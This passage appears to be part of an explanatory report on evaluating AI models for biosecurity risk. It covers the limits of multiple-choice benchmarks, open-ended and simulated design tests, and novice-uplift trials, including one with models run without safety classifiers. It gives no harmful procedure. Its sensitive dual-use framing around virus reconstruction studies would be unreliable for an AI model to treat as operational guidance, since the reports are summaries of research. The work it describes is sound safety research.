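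An evaluator who uses WMDP to check a model-graded run can't rely on those controls alone, because the benchmark's best-documented weakness is that models can guess answers from the options. The options-only test is easy to add, since it needs no new questions and a program can score it.

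## What do multiple-choice tests miss about practical help?

A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Someone doing laboratory work needs a complete procedure, with the steps in the right order and enough detail to follow, and then has to carry it out by hand. A model that recognises every correct step may still write a procedure that doesn't work, and the person may fail to carry out even a good one.

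### From the right option to a working procedure

Take a common teaching experiment, counting the live cells in a packet of baker's yeast. A student stirs some yeast into water, spreads a little of the mixture on a dish of nutrient jelly and waits two days. Each live cell grows into a visible dot, called a colony, and the student counts the colonies. An evaluator could ask a model about the parts of this experiment separately:

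- What sets the liquid nutrients into a jelly? (Agar)
- Why sterilise the nutrients first? (To kill other microbes)
- What temperature suits the yeast? (About 30 °C)
- The mixture contains 100 million cells per millilitre. How much should the student dilute it so that a tenth of a millilitre gives about 100 colonies? (100,000 times)

Suppose the model picks the correct option every time. The evaluator then asks for a full plan. In the model's plan, the student mixes the nutrients with agar, sterilises the mixture, pours the dishes, stirs a gram of yeast into 100 millilitres of sterile water, spreads a tenth of a millilitre on each dish, and keeps the dishes at 30 °C.

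The plan leaves out the dilution, so about ten million cells land on each dish and grow into a continuous film with no separate colonies to count. The model could work out the dilution when a question mentioned it, but the request for a plan didn't mention it.

A grader with a rubric could easily miss how serious this is. If the dilution is one of six equally weighted items, the plan still scores 0.83, although the experiment can't work. Other plans could include every step and still fail. One might have the student add the yeast before sterilising, which would kill it. Another might say "dilute as needed", which is correct but no use to a beginner.

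The problem grows with the length of the procedure. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 36% of its plans will be free of errors. Real procedures are often more forgiving, because some mistakes do little harm and people can try again. Even so, a model can score high on separate steps and still have a low rate of working plans.

A plan's usefulness also depends on who is using it. A microbiologist would probably notice the missing dilution before starting, while a novice would find out two days later. The novice might describe the film to the model, which could well suggest diluting the mixture. A model that writes flawed plans can therefore still be useful if it diagnoses errors well.

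### Tests that ask for the remedy

Open-ended ProtocolQA tests that kind of diagnosis. The model has to describe the remedy in its own words instead of picking it from a list, and a model grader marks the answer. OpenAI's expert threshold is a consensus score of 54%, which is far below a perfect score.

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of its 52 unpublished procedures. The questions cover mistakes in carrying out a step as well as errors in the written instructions. Wallace and colleagues based their expert threshold on only 12 test-takers, so it depends heavily on the two or three best scores.

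Questions about the same procedure are also likely to be related. Near the threshold, a model's score would have a margin of error of about 8 points if all 156 questions were independent, and about 13 points if each group of three counted as one question. OpenAI also used both tests to assess a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

Both tests remove the clues that a list of options provides, but the model can still learn from the question that something has gone wrong. In the yeast experiment, the equivalent question would describe the film on the dish. A model could answer it correctly and still leave the dilution out of its own plan.

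### A harder LAB-Bench

LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks and replaces multiple choice with open answers. Its troubleshooting section, ProtocolQA2, uses longer and more complex procedures than the original, and the model sometimes has to find the error in a published document. Every model that Laurent and colleagues tested did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in the areas that both cover.

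It is unclear whether the reported differences in accuracy, 26% to 46%, are percentage points or relative falls. If a model scored 80% on LAB-Bench, a 46-point fall would leave it at 34%, and a 46% relative fall would leave it at 43%.

On either reading, the drop doesn't isolate the effect of removing the answer options, because most of the questions are also new and many require the model to open a file or find a source. A model might do worse because it can no longer recognise the answer in a list, because the new question is harder, or because it never found the right document.

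One part of LABBench2 separates these causes better. It tests understanding of 101 scientific figures by giving the model the figure itself, the whole paper that contains it, or only a question, in which case the model must find the paper. Scores were highest with the figure, lower with the paper, and lowest with only the question. Since the figures are the same, much of the loss must come from locating the information. A model with this weakness could still help someone who already has the right paper, but would be less useful to a novice who doesn't know what to look for.

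### Limiting what the grader has to judge

Open-ended answers usually have to be graded by a model again. A fixed answer key reduces the reliance on the model's judgment, as in the free-text yogurt question, because the model only has to look for one known answer.

The model can still match the answer key by listing every change it can think of. In the yeast experiment, a response that suggests new yeast, a lower temperature, fresh agar and a greater dilution contains the right answer, but a student would not know which to try first. Laurent and colleagues address this in ProtocolQA2 by telling the model to give only one important error. The question writers also had to choose errors that would clearly cause the described result, which makes a second, equally good answer less likely.

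A complete plan is harder to mark because there may be many good ones. CloningQA, another part of LABBench2, asks for a full design for inserting DNA into a carrier, including the materials and every step. The model writes the design in a simple formal language, and a program simulates the steps and checks the product. Any design that works in the simulation passes, so scoring doesn't depend on a single correct answer or a grader's opinion. However, CloningQA has only 14 tasks, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 26 points.

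Reflection AI used a similar approach in its DNA design task, where a model divides a sequence into fragments that can be joined again. Each design must pass four automatic checks and gets no partial credit. Like most of the models, Beam solved all ten tasks at least once, but it passed only 23 of its 28 completed attempts. In four of the five failures, the fragments lacked valid overlaps, and the fifth was a refusal. A person relying on a single attempt would sometimes get an unusable design from a model that can do the task.

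Reflection AI cautions that a passing design might still fail in a laboratory. A program can check whether the fragments fit together on paper, but not how well someone handles them.

### Novices at a computer

Researchers can measure practical help more directly by giving a task to people with and people without access to a model. The difference in performance between the two groups is called uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured it on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

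Using the models raised novices' statistically adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Experts without models scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen test, the same three scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The exception was the Molecular Biology test, where novices with models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

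Most of the tasks were benchmark questions, which makes these results less surprising. A novice who copies a model's answers will do better on a test the model can pass. The study therefore measures how well people can get correct answers out of a model, which is only part of carrying out an experiment.

Even so, novices using models often scored lower than the best model did alone. On the Molecular Biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the assisted novices. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. The assisted novices did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, scoring 27.8% to its 21.1%. Participants also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. When those with models reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time.

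The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, did most of the written and multiple-choice tests, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, possibly because both groups had received the most useful paper. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of that task's instructions.

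Reflection AI instead asked 20 people without a science education to write a complete plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They had five hours; ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored each plan against a rubric that covered 14 parts of the procedure and how far the plan progressed through them in sequence.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Both models had scored about twice the expert reference on the Human Pathogen test, so models can answer questions about laboratory work even when most of the people using them fail to produce a plan.

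Some of the zeros may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, since Beam refused 62.9% of the requests related to catastrophic harm on BioTIER. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't really support that conclusion, because it had no group with only the internet and was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Novices in a laboratory

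The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and working with DNA. Together, the tasks modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

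Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, which are separate systems that block dangerous exchanges. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and cloning questions. The trial was therefore a fairly direct test of whether models that score high on those benchmarks also help novices in practice.

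| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in cell culture fell just short of significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). The second comparison is somewhat less reliable because regular attendees may have differed between the groups. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

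Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with models, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%.

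For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without. This suggests some benefit, but the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task cannot reach its later steps, so an early lead tends to carry through to them. Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

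The participants' conversations help explain why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often analysed sequences incorrectly and recommended the wrong fragments and materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like.

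### Do benchmarks overstate practical help?

The trial supports the view that multiple-choice tests miss part of what practical help requires, at least for novices. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention and may not notice when the answer is wrong, so they may get less help than the model's score suggests. Zhang and colleagues found part of this gap even when people only had to answer questions at a computer. In the laboratory, participants also needed manual skill, which a text conversation can only partly teach.

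Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how much the models would help and how well novices would do without them.

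Alternatively, the trial may have been too small, and its models too old, to rule out substantial help. Only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models have also improved, as later scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show. More practice with models, or better tools built around them, might have helped the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

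Success would have been easier in the trial than outside it, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Both groups had these advantages, so it is unclear whether they made the models' contribution look larger or smaller.

The trial is reasonably good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence against a moderate benefit, and provides little evidence about newer models or more experienced users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two novice studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success. People with basic university training in biology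 may benefit more than novices, according to the review, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

Larger and more frequent trials would help settle the matter. In a post by one of the trial's authors, METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time is the greater obstacle. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. An evaluator therefore can't repeat such a trial for every version of a model in an elicitation run. METR proposes running one about every six months to check how well the cheaper benchmarks predict practical help.

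### What a low score still shows

Benchmarks can be useful even if a high score is only weak evidence that a model can give practical help. Someone who wants to grow cells needs to know, or find out, how to keep them alive, and a model that lacks this knowledge can't supply it, however clearly it writes. Such knowledge is necessary for help but not sufficient, so a low score can be stronger evidence that a model can't help than a high score is that it can.

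Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice substantial practical help. Suppose also that 95% of models that could give such help would pass a knowledge test, but so would 60% of those that could not. Passing would raise the chance that the model could help from 20% to only 28%, while failing would lower it to 3%. These numbers are invented, but failing is stronger evidence than passing whenever nearly all helpful models pass a test and many unhelpful ones do too.

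The argument holds only if the model tried to answer and the test covers knowledge a novice would need. A low score on obscure facts would mean little if a novice could succeed without them or easily look them up.

Developers often compare models with experts, but a novice may benefit from a model that scores below expert level. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored about 5% in Zhang and colleagues' study, while experts scored about 22%. A model that scored 15% would fall short of the experts but still score about three times as high as the novices. Before arguing that a low score means a model offers little help, an evaluator should compare that score with how novices do without the model.

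METR notes that companies could until recently use below-expert scores to help rule out risk, but that they can no longer do this with most of the older biology benchmarks. Harder tests can make this possible again if their difficulty comes from skills a novice would need help with. Writing a complete design that passes a simulation is a better candidate for such a test than recalling a more obscure fact.
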